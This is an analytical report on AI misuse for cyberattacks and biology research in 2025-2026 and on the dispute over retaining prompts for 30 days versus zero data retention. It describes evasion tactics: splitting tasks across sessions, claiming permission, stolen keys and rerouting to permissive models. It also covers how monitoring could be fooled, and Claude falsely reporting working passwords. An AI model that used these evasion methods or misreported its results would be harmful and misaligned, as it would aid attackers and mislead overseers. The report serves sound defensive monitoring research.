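Later reports disagree. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (July 2026) still found that most actors preferred bypassing the safeguards on commercial models to hosting their own. In Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, published the same month, Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, also said that hackers were more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, because open models require expertise and computing power.

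ReliaQuest's review found growing interest in uncensored open-weight models, because they behave predictably and nobody can cut off access to them. Many users accepted a weaker model in return. ReliaQuest still thinks safeguards are worthwhile, because pushing someone from a strong model to a weaker one makes their attack less effective.

The strongest claim comes from *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cybersecurity Threats* (2026), a report covering January to June by Flashpoint, a company that sells intelligence about criminal forums. It describes a "profound operational shift" towards AI tools that criminals run on their own machines. Flashpoint counted over 22 million posts that discussed or advertised AI for criminal purposes, but the report gives no count of people running models privately. It also says that criminals now do less of their development and troubleshooting in public. They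 may need less help because they have working models on their own machines, or because hosted models have become easier to use, and the number of posts is not enough to tell which.

These sources may describe different people. Check Point supports its conclusion with detailed cases, while ReliaQuest mostly reports what forum users recommend to each other, and people often recommend things they haven't managed to do. A small-time fraudster can write emails with a weak model on a home computer in the same month that people carrying out serious break-ins use the best hosted models. On this evidence, some low-end work had probably moved away from commercial models by mid-2026, but they remained the usual choice for the demanding work that researchers could examine.

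### The forecast that skilled groups would move

In *LLMs & Ransomware* (December 2025), SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, predicted that the most capable criminals would be the first to leave AI providers for local models, which "will be the default for higher-end crews" once someone has optimised them. It reasoned that these models give users more control, send less information to providers and have fewer safeguards. SentinelLABS expected several trends, including wider use of local models in malicious software, to grow over the following 12 to 24 months, so the forecast runs to the end of 2027.

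In the serious cases documented in the first months of 2026, the actors used monitored commercial models rather than open-weight ones. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes one person who broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. He used Claude Code for the intrusion and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse what he had taken, giving 1,088 prompts over 34 sessions. The campaign lasted about seven weeks, so a 30-day window could not have covered all of it, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI received all of the requests.

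The same review describes Bissa Scanner, a platform for attacking websites in bulk, with more than 900 confirmed victims. Its operator used Claude through ordinary commercial access to improve the software and pick out the most valuable victims. In under a week, another skilled developer used a commercial programming tool from ByteDance to build VoidLink, a set of malware with more than 88,000 lines of code. Check Point at first thought a whole team had built it.

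EvilTokens, a paid service for committing email fraud, is partial evidence for the forecast. Its operators used open-weight Llama models for the riskiest writing and an OpenAI model only for translating stolen emails, which looks innocent. Check Point interprets this as an attempt to keep the incriminating work away from OpenAI's closer monitoring. However, the operators accessed the Llama models through Groq, a hosting company that could in principle have monitored the requests, rather than running the models themselves.

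SentinelLABS also predicted that criminals would increasingly split a task across several sessions and providers and assemble the results themselves. The cases fit this part of the forecast better. Check Point found that more advanced actors were combining commercial and open models to suit the task, and breaking work into smaller requests that looked less risky. These actors partly stay and partly move, leaving some of the evidence with each provider. This makes comparing activity over time more useful, but limits what any one company can find.

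One case in Google's May report could support either side. Criminals planned to attack many organisations at once through a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and Google has high confidence that they used an AI model to help find and exploit it. Google doesn't believe the model was Gemini. It could have been an open-weight model on a private machine or another company's hosted model.

Claims of self-hosting also need checking. Xanthorox, a toolkit sold to criminals, was advertised as private, self-hosted AI that could write ransomware and fraudulent emails. Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. Customers who thought they had escaped monitoring were sending requests to the companies they wanted to avoid. An analyst who believed the advertisement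 would have wrongly counted these customers as having moved away from monitored services.

### Stolen keys, resold accounts and exposed servers

Someone who wants to avoid a ban has more options than an account in their own name or a private server. Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it's doing the break-in* (2026) lists four routes that Check Point found: abusing commercial models, using stolen credentials, hosting an open-weight model and buying access to a tool built for crime. Stolen credentials let a thief use the best hosted models while another customer is charged for the use and blamed for it.

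Bissa Scanner searched its victims' files for keys to Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI services. A key is a string of characters that identifies a paying customer to an API. Check Point thinks the operator probably wanted the keys for later attacks, so that a provider would attribute the activity to the legitimate account holder.

Other attackers look for AI systems that their owners have left open to the internet. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (October 2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. It received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, mostly from people or programs looking for usable models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed settings. One operator sent the decoy complete instructions for an AI agent meant to find new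 victims, steal their data and install cryptocurrency-mining software. Symantec says this approach keeps the attacker anonymous, avoids bans and leaves the owner with the cost. In *Proof Over Prediction* (2026), Zenity reports that its decoys also recorded attackers using exposed AI services against third parties without the owners' knowledge.

How much of this a company can see depends on where the model runs.

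| Route | Who could log the requests | What comparison over time could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Own account on a hosted model | The provider | Related requests from different sessions |
| Stolen key or resold account | The provider, under another customer's name | A change from the account's usual activity |
| Criminal service built on hosted models, such as Xanthorox | The provider, with many buyers behind each account | Unrelated harmful projects in one account |
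| Someone else's exposed open-weight model | The owner of the server | Unfamiliar requests and unexplained costs |
| Open-weight model on a private machine | Nobody else | Nothing |

Comparing activity over time can help detect a stolen key, because a thief's requests may be unusual only for that customer. Suppose a company uses its key heavily on weekdays and hardly at all at weekends, and a thief starts using it on a Saturday. On Sunday evening, a two-day window covers only the weekend of the theft, so it can't show that the company's weekends are usually quiet. A 30-day window also includes the four previous weekends for comparison.

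But the provider can notice this change in usage from the number and timing of requests alone, without keeping any prompts. It needs the content to tell a thief from an employee with an urgent deadline, or to find out whom the thief has attacked. Stolen keys are therefore a strong argument for a long record of usage and a weaker one for a long record of everyone's text. They are also a problem for zero data retention (ZDR), because a thief with a ZDR customer's key would have a strong hosted model and face mainly single-request checks, unless the provider watched for changes in usage.

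Pooled accounts are harder to detect. A reseller can spread one attacker's requests over many accounts and put many people's requests through each of them, so an account's history no longer describes one person. Google suggests that providers look for signs of the network services resellers use. A monitor that groups requests by content, like the one Brown and colleagues tested, could also link related requests across accounts without knowing who sent them.

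Resold access also complicates displacement, because a banned user can buy another account instead of moving to an open-weight model. The provider may then record a successful ban while the same project continues on the provider's servers, but it also gets another chance to catch the project. The earlier formula assumes that everyone who tries again uses an open-weight model, where the provider can do nothing. If half of them return to the hosted model instead, the provider catches some a second time, provided that it kept enough of the first account's history to recognise the project.

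### The people nobody sees

Anyone who successfully moves to a private machine leaves no record with a provider and may leave little on forums. Check Point says that more capable actors leave far fewer traces in open forums than beginners who ask for help there. SentinelLABS calls outside knowledge of how attackers use these models "severely limited" because most of it comes from providers' own reports. A provider can report only what happens on its own service.

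Known cases can badly distort estimates of how many actors stay on hosted models if those who move are less likely to be discovered. Suppose 100 skilled groups use AI, half on hosted models and half on private ones. If 20% of the groups on hosted models become publicly known, but only 2% of the others do, the known cases will include ten groups that stayed and one that moved. Hosted models would then account for 91% of known cases, although only half of the groups used them.

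Three cases are better evidence because providers did not discover them, and the way they were discovered could have revealed a private model just as easily. Researchers learned about the Mexican break-ins from material on the attacker's servers, about Bissa Scanner from a server its operator had left exposed, and about VoidLink from its developer's security mistakes. All three involved commercial services, but three cases are very few. If half of all skilled attackers used only private models, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that three randomly chosen cases all involved hosted models. Attackers who leave servers exposed may also be less careful about which model they use.

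Every operation in Check Point's March and April review came to light through an attacker's mistake or a provider's monitoring, and Check Point says that operations which avoid both remain unclassified. The evidence shows that some capable actors were still using hosted models in early 2026, but not what share had left or how many more left once GLM-5.3 was available. Researchers could learn more by recording which models they find whenever police seize an attacker's computers, since that evidence doesn't depend on a provider noticing the attacker.

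## Whether monitoring catches only careless actors

The case against long-term monitoring assumes that the people who stay on hosted models are careless, and that single-request checks would catch most of them anyway. "Careless" here usually also means unskilled and small-time. If that is right, monitoring mainly catches people who do little damage.

Skill, resources and care are separate qualities in a person who misuses AI. Technical skill is what they can do without help, such as finding an unknown flaw in a program. Resources are money, staff, equipment and time. Care is the effort they make to stay unnoticed and anonymous. A provider's chance of catching them depends largely on their care, while the damage they can do depends more on their skill and resources, and AI models can now supply some of the skill.

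### Skill without care, and care without resources

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One French-speaking criminal, known as frkoo, ran a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Building this took some skill, but frkoo exposed the address of a server used in the attacks and the access codes for several Telegram bots.

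A lone hacktivist (someone who hacks for political reasons) had fewer resources and took more care. They attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen API keys, switching between keys so their requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. They broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

People can also be careful in one way and careless in another. They may word their requests cautiously, hide their identity or clean up the files they leave on servers, but few do all three. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of AI logs that attackers left exposed, describes a hacking toolkit called Hephaestus. Its operators divided each attack among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the whole plan. The models hardly resisted, and the operators ran campaigns for several months. But they left behind enough files for Talos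 to reconstruct how the toolkit worked.

A check on a single request can't make use of a careless server setup or link the real name in a harmless document to someone who was breaking into a company an hour earlier.

### A state-sponsored group on a hosted model

The espionage operation against thirty targets, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, is the best-documented case of a capable group using a hosted model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the operation as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group mostly used ordinary open-source programs to scan networks and crack passwords, and put its own effort into the software that let Claude Code run them.

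People chose the targets and approved the main steps, doing 10% to 20% of the total work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw, write an exploit and break in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. The group told Claude that its members worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences.

The group therefore worded its requests carefully but did not slow them down. At its busiest it sent thousands of requests, several a second, which no human user could do. Anthropic says the attack was eventually detected in mid-September 2025 because it was sustained, but doesn't specify the signals. Brown and colleagues say Anthropic combined evidence from separate sessions, which is plausible because each task looked legitimate on its own.

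By then the group had broken into a handful of its targets, which included major technology companies and government agencies. In one theft, Claude copied password data from a database and created a hidden account so the group could return. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams, and banning the Claude accounts could not revoke that access. Claude often claimed to have working passwords when it didn't, and this unreliability may have limited the damage more than any safeguard did.

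Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning victims. That would have been much harder without stored prompts. But Claude's work on a target continued across sessions over several days, and Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so it might have caught the campaign as well with seven days of records as with 30. The GTG-1002 case is good evidence that comparing sessions can catch a state-sponsored group, but much weaker evidence for keeping records for a month.

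Some state-linked groups were still using Claude in 2026, which weakens the objection that open-weight models have improved since 2025 and such a group would use one today. Anthropic describes Russian-speaking operators, whom public reporting links to the state hacking group Midnight Blizzard, who targeted more than 20 government, military and diplomatic organisations. They had Claude rebuild their malware whenever security software recognised it. Another user, apparently a researcher in China's defence industry, ran a private model on an internal network but still used Claude to write software for planning attacks on air defences. Nobody knows how many others use only a private model.

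### VoidLink and the intruder with a CV

VoidLink, malware that Check Point first mistook for a team's work, came from a skilled developer with few resources. According to Check Point Research, the developer wrote a detailed specification and had ByteDance's hosted programming agent turn it into a 30-week plan for three imaginary teams. The agent then did the work in under a week. Check Point's researchers could not tell from the malware that a model had written it. They learned this from planning documents the developer had left exposed, and they don't mention any warning from ByteDance.

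A 30-day window would have covered the whole project, but so would a seven-day one. The specification also described much of the project in one place, so a good check of a single conversation might have detected it.

By contrast, the hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 was careless. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a man who gave instructions as vague as "recon this" and let Claude find the weaknesses, write the exploits and collect the data. He also asked Claude to improve his CV, which contained his full name, location and education. In another session he confirmed his home IP address.

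The hacker was using someone else's Claude account, which OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* traces to a software developer who built websites with it. Someone broke into the developer's server on 2 February 2026 and copied the whole Claude installation two weeks later. In the logs, both men then use the same Claude instance. The hacker's files also contained other stolen Claude installations, so closing one account might not have stopped him.

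His attacks became known when the owner of a server he had taken over downloaded his files and gave them to OALABS. Neither account mentions whether Anthropic or OpenAI had already noticed him, so their monitoring may have failed, or it may have detected him without the public hearing about it.

His case still undermines the claim that single-request checks catch careless people. He was extremely careless, yet the models rarely blocked him, and when they did, he usually reworded the request and insisted again that he had permission.

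Claude's nine blocks might have been enough to prompt a review, and a provider can count blocks without keeping any prompts. But honest security work also triggers blocks, as OALABS found several times while using Claude to build a tool for analysing the hacker's logs. To distinguish the hacker from an honest researcher, a reviewer would need the wider record, including his estimates of what the stolen data would sell for. The CV would then identify him, although no safety check would flag a CV.

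| Actor | Skill | Resources | Care | How the work came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | High | State backing | Disguised its tasks, but worked at inhuman speed | Anthropic detected it |
| VoidLink's developer | High | One person | Left planning documents exposed | Check Point found the documents |
| Lone hacktivist | Unclear, as Claude did much of the work | One person with stolen keys | Blended in with the keys' owners | Anthropic's investigation |
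| frkoo | Fairly high | Ten rented servers and criminal associates | Mixed | Anthropic's investigation |
| Intruder described by OALABS | Low | Stolen Claude installations | Very poor | A server's owner found his files |

The ratings are rough judgements, but no column predicts the others well.

### What 832 banned accounts can show

A larger set of cases better shows how skill relates to danger among the people a provider catches. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyberattacks. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. Guru and colleagues used only those with enough detail to match the person's actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 such actions.

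They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

- **Threat (up to 35 points):** how clear the harmful intent was, how skilled the person seemed, what intelligence linked the person to known attackers, and how the account tried to avoid detection.
- **Vulnerability (up to 35 points):** how much the model could help with the requested harm, with more points for tools that can act automatically.
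- **Impact (up to 30 points):** the actual or possible consequences of the model's help.

Claude itself graded technical skill from each person's prompts and use of tools.

The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, which means that differences in skill account for roughly 8% of the variation in the other components. When Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score, the ranking barely changed and the top six accounts stayed in the same order.

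The tasks people gave the model were a better guide to risk than the number of techniques they used. The average risk score was 46.8, but the 54 people who used Claude to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network averaged 56.4. GTG-1002 scored 100, although it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts.

Among the people Anthropic caught, low skill did not mean low risk, and the sample included at least one of the most capable groups. The study gives less evidence about how careful these people were. Avoiding detection is part of the threat score, but there is no separate published figure for it. About 84% of the people used Claude to help evade security measures, but this mostly means hiding malware from victims' security software, which is different from hiding from Anthropic.

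The study can't show what share of capable actors Anthropic missed. Suppose 200 of the 832 accounts belonged to highly capable people. If Anthropic catches 80% of such people, it missed 50 of 250. If it catches 5%, it missed 3,800 of 4,000. The 832 accounts would look the same in either case. They are also a tiny and unusual selection of banned accounts. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts for violations of all kinds in the first half of 2026 alone.

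The rise from 33% to 56% is ambiguous for a similar reason. Suppose there are 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk actors in each half of the year. In the first half, Anthropic catches 20% of the low-risk actors (200) and 10% of the higher-risk ones (100), so a third of those caught are higher-risk. If better detection lets it catch 25% of the higher-risk actors (250) in the second half, while it still catches 20% of the low-risk ones, the higher-risk share rises to 56% although nobody's behaviour has changed. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also point to more requests for work inside victims' networks, but those requests come from the same selected accounts.

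Selection could also distort the weak correlation between skill and damage. If the skilled actors who do the most damage are the best at avoiding detection, they will be missing from the sample, and skill will appear to matter less than it does.

Cisco Talos reached nearly the opposite conclusion from logs that no provider had selected, finding that a person's existing skill largely determines what they can accomplish with AI. Beginners produced malware that technically worked but that they could hardly maintain or improve, while experts built effective tools for breaking into systems. The two findings partly measure different things. Anthropic scored what people asked for and how serious the consequences might be, whereas Talos judged the quality of the results. These can differ, as with the intruder OALABS described, who broke into 14 companies but whose logs contain no proof that he made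 money from it.

Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers of all skill levels in the Talos logs mostly used closed models. This evidence doesn't depend on what providers detect, but Talos could study only people who had left their logs exposed, so its sample also leaves out careful people.

Providers could use logs from exposed servers to test their monitoring. If outside researchers found 50 attackers through these servers and the provider had already banned 20 of them, its monitoring would have caught 40% of that group. This comparison would estimate recall on real misuse without relying on the provider's own discoveries. The estimate would probably be too high for careful attackers, but nobody seems to have published one even for careless attackers.

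### Research that could support biological weapons

The users in the most worrying disclosures of 2026 were skilled and careful. *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* (Combs, 2026) reported on 10 September that Anthropic had described people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In the five cases Anthropic gives, the users were working scientists with institutional backing. The company does not claim that they meant any harm, since the same research could lead to vaccines or medicines. The users or their suppliers disguised the users' locations because Anthropic doesn't offer its models in their countries.

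In May 2026 a classifier that checks individual requests blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Anthropic investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude through a service with zero data retention (ZDR), which hid the content of their requests. The platform's developers also used Claude through accounts without ZDR.

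Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator returned within days. Over the following weeks, the developers changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. The virus research also continued. Claude helped edit its results, and Anthropic inferred from this that the work had gone beyond a proposal. The single-request check was enough to start the investigation. Anthropic began with one suspicious application, and continued observation gave it evidence of an active research programme.

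The other cases differ in how much time mattered:

- **Bird flu.** A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how the virus adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked this on the stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest, and Anthropic judged that they gave mainly clerical help.
- **Poxviruses.** Someone used Opus 5 to write an entire grant application in about an hour. The classifier let it through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The account belonged to a reseller, and its logins came through the same intermediary computers as a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned.
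- **Venoms and toxins.** Two researchers worked on compounds that could become drugs or poisons. The classifier mostly allowed it, since its purpose is to keep known biological weapons out of the hands of novices. Anthropic banned both for using Claude from a country where it isn't available.

Long-term monitoring is most likely to have helped in the bird flu case, because a research plan that develops over weeks is easier to recognise when its parts are seen together. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it found the researcher or whether it would have missed the work with a shorter record. It didn't need a long record of text to link the poxvirus account to other accounts, and location information was enough to ban the two toxin researchers.

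One of the toxin researchers also wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and asked it to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague. That request means little unless the provider can also see which toxins the researcher was redesigning in other conversations.

Anthropic made fuller use of its records when it searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for harm. A seven-day search would probably have found fewer, but the company published no such comparison. It concludes that safe access to advanced biology requires information about accounts and institutions as well as retained data. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, because three months earlier it had begun to require 30 days' retention for its most capable models. The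 cases show that monitoring can catch skilled people who try to hide, but they support keeping some records more strongly than they support keeping them for a month.

### How much it is worth to catch careless people

Long-term monitoring could be very valuable even if most of the people it catches are careless. Its value depends on how many of them there are, how much damage each could do, and how many would have gotten past checks on single requests.

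Careless or unsophisticated misuse can affect many people. The intruder with the CV got into 14 companies. In April 2026, Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which conversed with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The technique was not new. Nobody could see the fraud from one conversation, because the instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app. Its scale became visible only across many conversations, but two weeks of conversations were enough to show it.

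Checks on single requests work against people who make no effort to hide their intent. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but that the safeguards were less consistent when he split the work into smaller tasks across later sessions. In the Talos logs, most people got past the safeguards just by claiming to have permission. Someone can therefore lack skill and leave a trail of personal details, yet still pass a check that examines one request.

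Better single-request checks would catch more careless actors. In one session, the OALABS intruder had Claude rank his victims by how much ransom they might pay, a request that ought to look suspicious on its own. He was using models at least one generation old. Anthropic found no cyberattacks using its most capable models, which have stronger safeguards, although attackers may have gone undetected there or had less access. A provider could run its latest single-request checks on the stored prompts of accounts it has banned. The more of those users the new checks would have stopped, the less a long monitoring window adds against careless misuse.

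Careful people also make mistakes, and the longer they work, the more chances they have to make one. If someone has a 1% chance of giving themselves away in each session, the chance of at least one mistake is about 18% over 20 sessions and 63% over 100. A long record makes such a mistake more useful, because investigators can connect it to what the person did before.

How much of long-term monitoring's value comes from each group depends heavily on how much damage the careful actors do. Suppose 100 careless actors would each cause one unit of damage, and ten careful actors would each cause ten. Suppose also that single-request checks stop 70 of the careless actors and none of the careful ones, and that monitoring over a long window then stops 15 of the remaining careless actors and one careful actor. The long window prevents 15 units of damage from careless actors and ten from the careful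 one, so most of its value comes from the careless group.

If better single-request checks stopped 95% of the careless actors, the window's benefit against them would fall from 15 units to 2.5. But if each careful actor would cause 100 units of damage, catching one would prevent far more harm than catching all the careless actors who got past those checks.

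## The 2026 dispute over keeping prompts for 30 days

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) on its most capable models. Organisations that used them had to accept that their prompts and the model's answers would be kept for 30 days. Less than three months later, Anthropic agreed to let business customers hold those records themselves, and OpenAI was already testing a similar system. Both companies say they need to compare requests over time, so the dispute was mostly about who should store the records and who may read them.

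### Anthropic's rule

The rule covers what Anthropic calls Mythos-class models, and any later models with similar capabilities. The first two were Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use, and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. The rule applies wherever customers use these models, including through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

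The 30-day rule changed nothing for most users, because Anthropic already kept the prompts of people on its consumer plans and of organisations without a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. The rule added records only for organisations that had ZDR, and even they could keep ZDR for older Claude models by using the new models in a separate workspace.

Besides citing the need to compare requests, Anthropic said the models were much more capable than earlier ones and could be used for malicious purposes as well as good ones. It called the rule a conservative approach.

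By default, nobody at Anthropic could read the stored conversations. A small set of approved reviewers could open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flagged something, and every access went into a log the reviewers could not alter. Eligible organisations could add their own encryption keys and receive records of who had opened the conversations.

Anthropic deleted the data automatically after 30 days, unless its systems had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, an early statement of the policy, gives the period as "at least 30 days" and makes an exception for anything under a safety investigation. The company could therefore track a customer for longer than a month only if something had aroused suspicion within the first 30 days.

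### Customers object

Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, the company wrote that the rule would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". In the same report, it called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span several requests.

The rule created practical problems for regulated businesses. A bank or law firm that lets another company hold its data may have to notify clients, change contracts and satisfy internal storage rules. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026), customers had objected only to Anthropic's staff doing the review, never to review itself.

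Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that the rule led companies like Microsoft to restrict internal use of the models, but gives no details. The article also says that storing proprietary data this way violates the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* says only that such storage is awkward to approve under the GDPR.

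OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access and what security tools can detect. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they suggest an attack. OpenAI promised to look for such patterns without letting its staff see the content, even when its systems flagged it. According to The Next Web, the early testers included Microsoft, and the Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers.

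On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), under which business customers would store the records in their own cloud accounts. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero data retention (ZDR).

The 30-day rule continued for organisations that Anthropic had not notified as eligible. Mint's *Anthropic data retention policy changed* reports that it also remained in force for non-enterprise customers. Willing's account, which presents Anthropic as dropping the requirement, is therefore too broad.

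Anthropic was probably already working on the new design when OpenAI made its offer, though the timing suggests that OpenAI forced the change. Help Net Security reports that eight members of a group representing the security chiefs of large American banks and other firms had spent months working on the design with Anthropic. OpenAI's offer gave dissatisfied customers an alternative, which may have hastened the announcement or made the temporary exemption more generous.

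### What the companies had released by December

Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) lists Anthropic's own platform and the Amazon and Google cloud services as supported, and says Microsoft's will follow. Anthropic's application page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, says that applying doesn't guarantee access.

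Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that EFS customers using Mythos and Fable must still keep prompts and responses for 30 days, but can now do so in their own cloud accounts. "Zero retention" therefore refers only to what Anthropic keeps, and customers must store records they might otherwise have deleted.

Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) explains that on Anthropic's platform the beta covers requests sent through the Messages API, the standard interface for prompts and answers. It doesn't automatically cover data stored by other features, such as uploaded files, the results of large batch jobs or Claude Managed Agents sessions.

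OpenAI had promised to begin rolling out Private Safety Processing and publish a technical white paper in September. By early November, its documentation included the feature and referred customers to an appendix of the white paper. The paper had presumably come out by then, but it is unclear whether OpenAI met its September date.

The documentation also describes two arrangements that give customers less control than ZDR. OpenAI may withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models after written notice. Under "Private Retention", it then keeps their content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and no person reviews the content unless the law requires it. Under "Safety Retention", which is only for investigating or preventing severe risks, OpenAI staff may read content that its classifiers have flagged.

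In August, one of the two companies insisted on retention and the other promised to avoid it. By November, both offered zero data retention (ZDR) to some customers and could require retention for others.

### Who stores, reads and acts

| Step | Anthropic's June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | With Anthropic or a cloud partner | In the customer's own cloud account | On the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's |
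| Who controls the keys | Anthropic or the partner, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
| What automated review reads | Stored prompts and answers | Encrypted records, which can include prompts, answers and the model's reasoning | Prompts and answers from related interactions |
| Who receives an alert | Anthropic | The customer in detail, Anthropic without the content | The customer in full, OpenAI only its category and severity |
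| Who can act on it | Anthropic, whose reviewers can read flagged content | Mainly the customer, who investigates and reports back | OpenAI, which decides on enforcement, and the customer, who can investigate and appeal |

With EFS, Anthropic's software makes occasional 15-minute scans of the stored records, according to Metz. If a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays in that company's environment. Anthropic says the scans cover a "rolling window" of traffic but doesn't say how long the window is, as Help Net Security noted in September. If the scans compare only the last few days of traffic, the rest of the 30 days' records are useful mainly for investigating after an alert.

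An alert is a "Safety Case", which Abdullahi describes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* as a report that gives the type of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the suspicious conversations. It contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team reviews those conversations and tells Anthropic what it found.

Exame reports that the customer's staff can't directly read the protected records the monitor uses. The customer's security team therefore probably needs its own copy of the conversations or a tool for unlocking the flagged ones. A customer that keeps no other logs may find an alert hard to investigate.

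OpenAI's Private Retention may have a different weakness. According to the documentation, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review, so it could miss much of a project that builds slowly. Suppose OpenAI kept a random 10% of unflagged requests (an invented figure). For a project of four innocent-looking requests, the chance of keeping at least two, the minimum for any comparison, would be about 5%.

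Customers also have to trust that the provider's staff can't see anything. Encrypting stored records doesn't hide a prompt from the provider's computers while the model is answering it. Metz reports that OpenAI is testing "private inference", which would hide the prompt even then.

*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, discusses two techniques that could help. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of the hardware that the machine's operator can't inspect. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running there. Tetali names software updates, incidents and appeals among the remaining challenges. Updates are difficult because a customer's check of one version of the monitor doesn't cover the next, which might search for different things or send more information out.

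### Four kinds of misuser

Neither company has published a test of its new system against real attackers, so conclusions about how the designs would perform against particular misusers are inferences from the published descriptions.

**A thief using a customer's credentials** should be the easiest to deal with, because the customer wants to catch the thief. Its security team can ask colleagues whether they made the requests and cancel the stolen key immediately. Anthropic lists signs of stolen credentials among the things EFS checks for.

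The main risk is delay. In the GTG-1002 operation, Claude took one to four hours to find a flaw and break in, so an alert that arrives on Friday night and goes unanswered until Monday would come too late for several victims. OpenAI's design has an advantage here because the company can act on its own signal while the customer's staff are away. Anthropic also receives an alert, but the published descriptions of EFS leave the response to the customer and don't cover when Anthropic would step in.

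**A rogue employee** may be easier for the employer to catch than for the provider. The employer can connect a conversation to a person and knows what that person's job requires, while the provider may see only a shared account. Both new designs could therefore work better against this kind of misuse than the June rule, as long as whoever reads the alerts is honest. A rogue employee on the security team could close the case as a false alarm.

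An employer may also prefer to dismiss the employee quietly. EFS customers are supposed to report back to Anthropic, but a report may not identify the employee. The employee could continue the project from a personal account, and Anthropic would not have the earlier prompts to compare with the new ones.

**A dishonest customer organisation** is much harder to catch, because the alert goes to the people responsible for the misuse. The covert platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude through a service with ZDR is a precedent. Under EFS, the operators of such a platform could tell Anthropic that every alert was a false alarm. They could also learn to avoid detection by varying their requests and seeing which ones produced alerts.

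They might be able to destroy the evidence too. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* warns that revoking a key makes all the data it protects permanently inaccessible within an hour. That page describes a general platform feature, and EFS may have extra protection against such deletion. A sudden revocation after an alert would look suspicious, but it would not show Anthropic what the customer had done.

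A provider that can't read the content has to judge the customer from the alerts alone. Suppose one customer in 1,000 is dishonest, and each month the monitor raises an alert for 80% of dishonest customers and 5% of honest ones. After one alert, the chance that the customer is dishonest is only about 1.6%. If the alerts are independent from month to month, alerts in three consecutive months raise that chance to about 80%. But they won't be independent for an honest company that tests other companies' security, since its ordinary work could trigger one every month.

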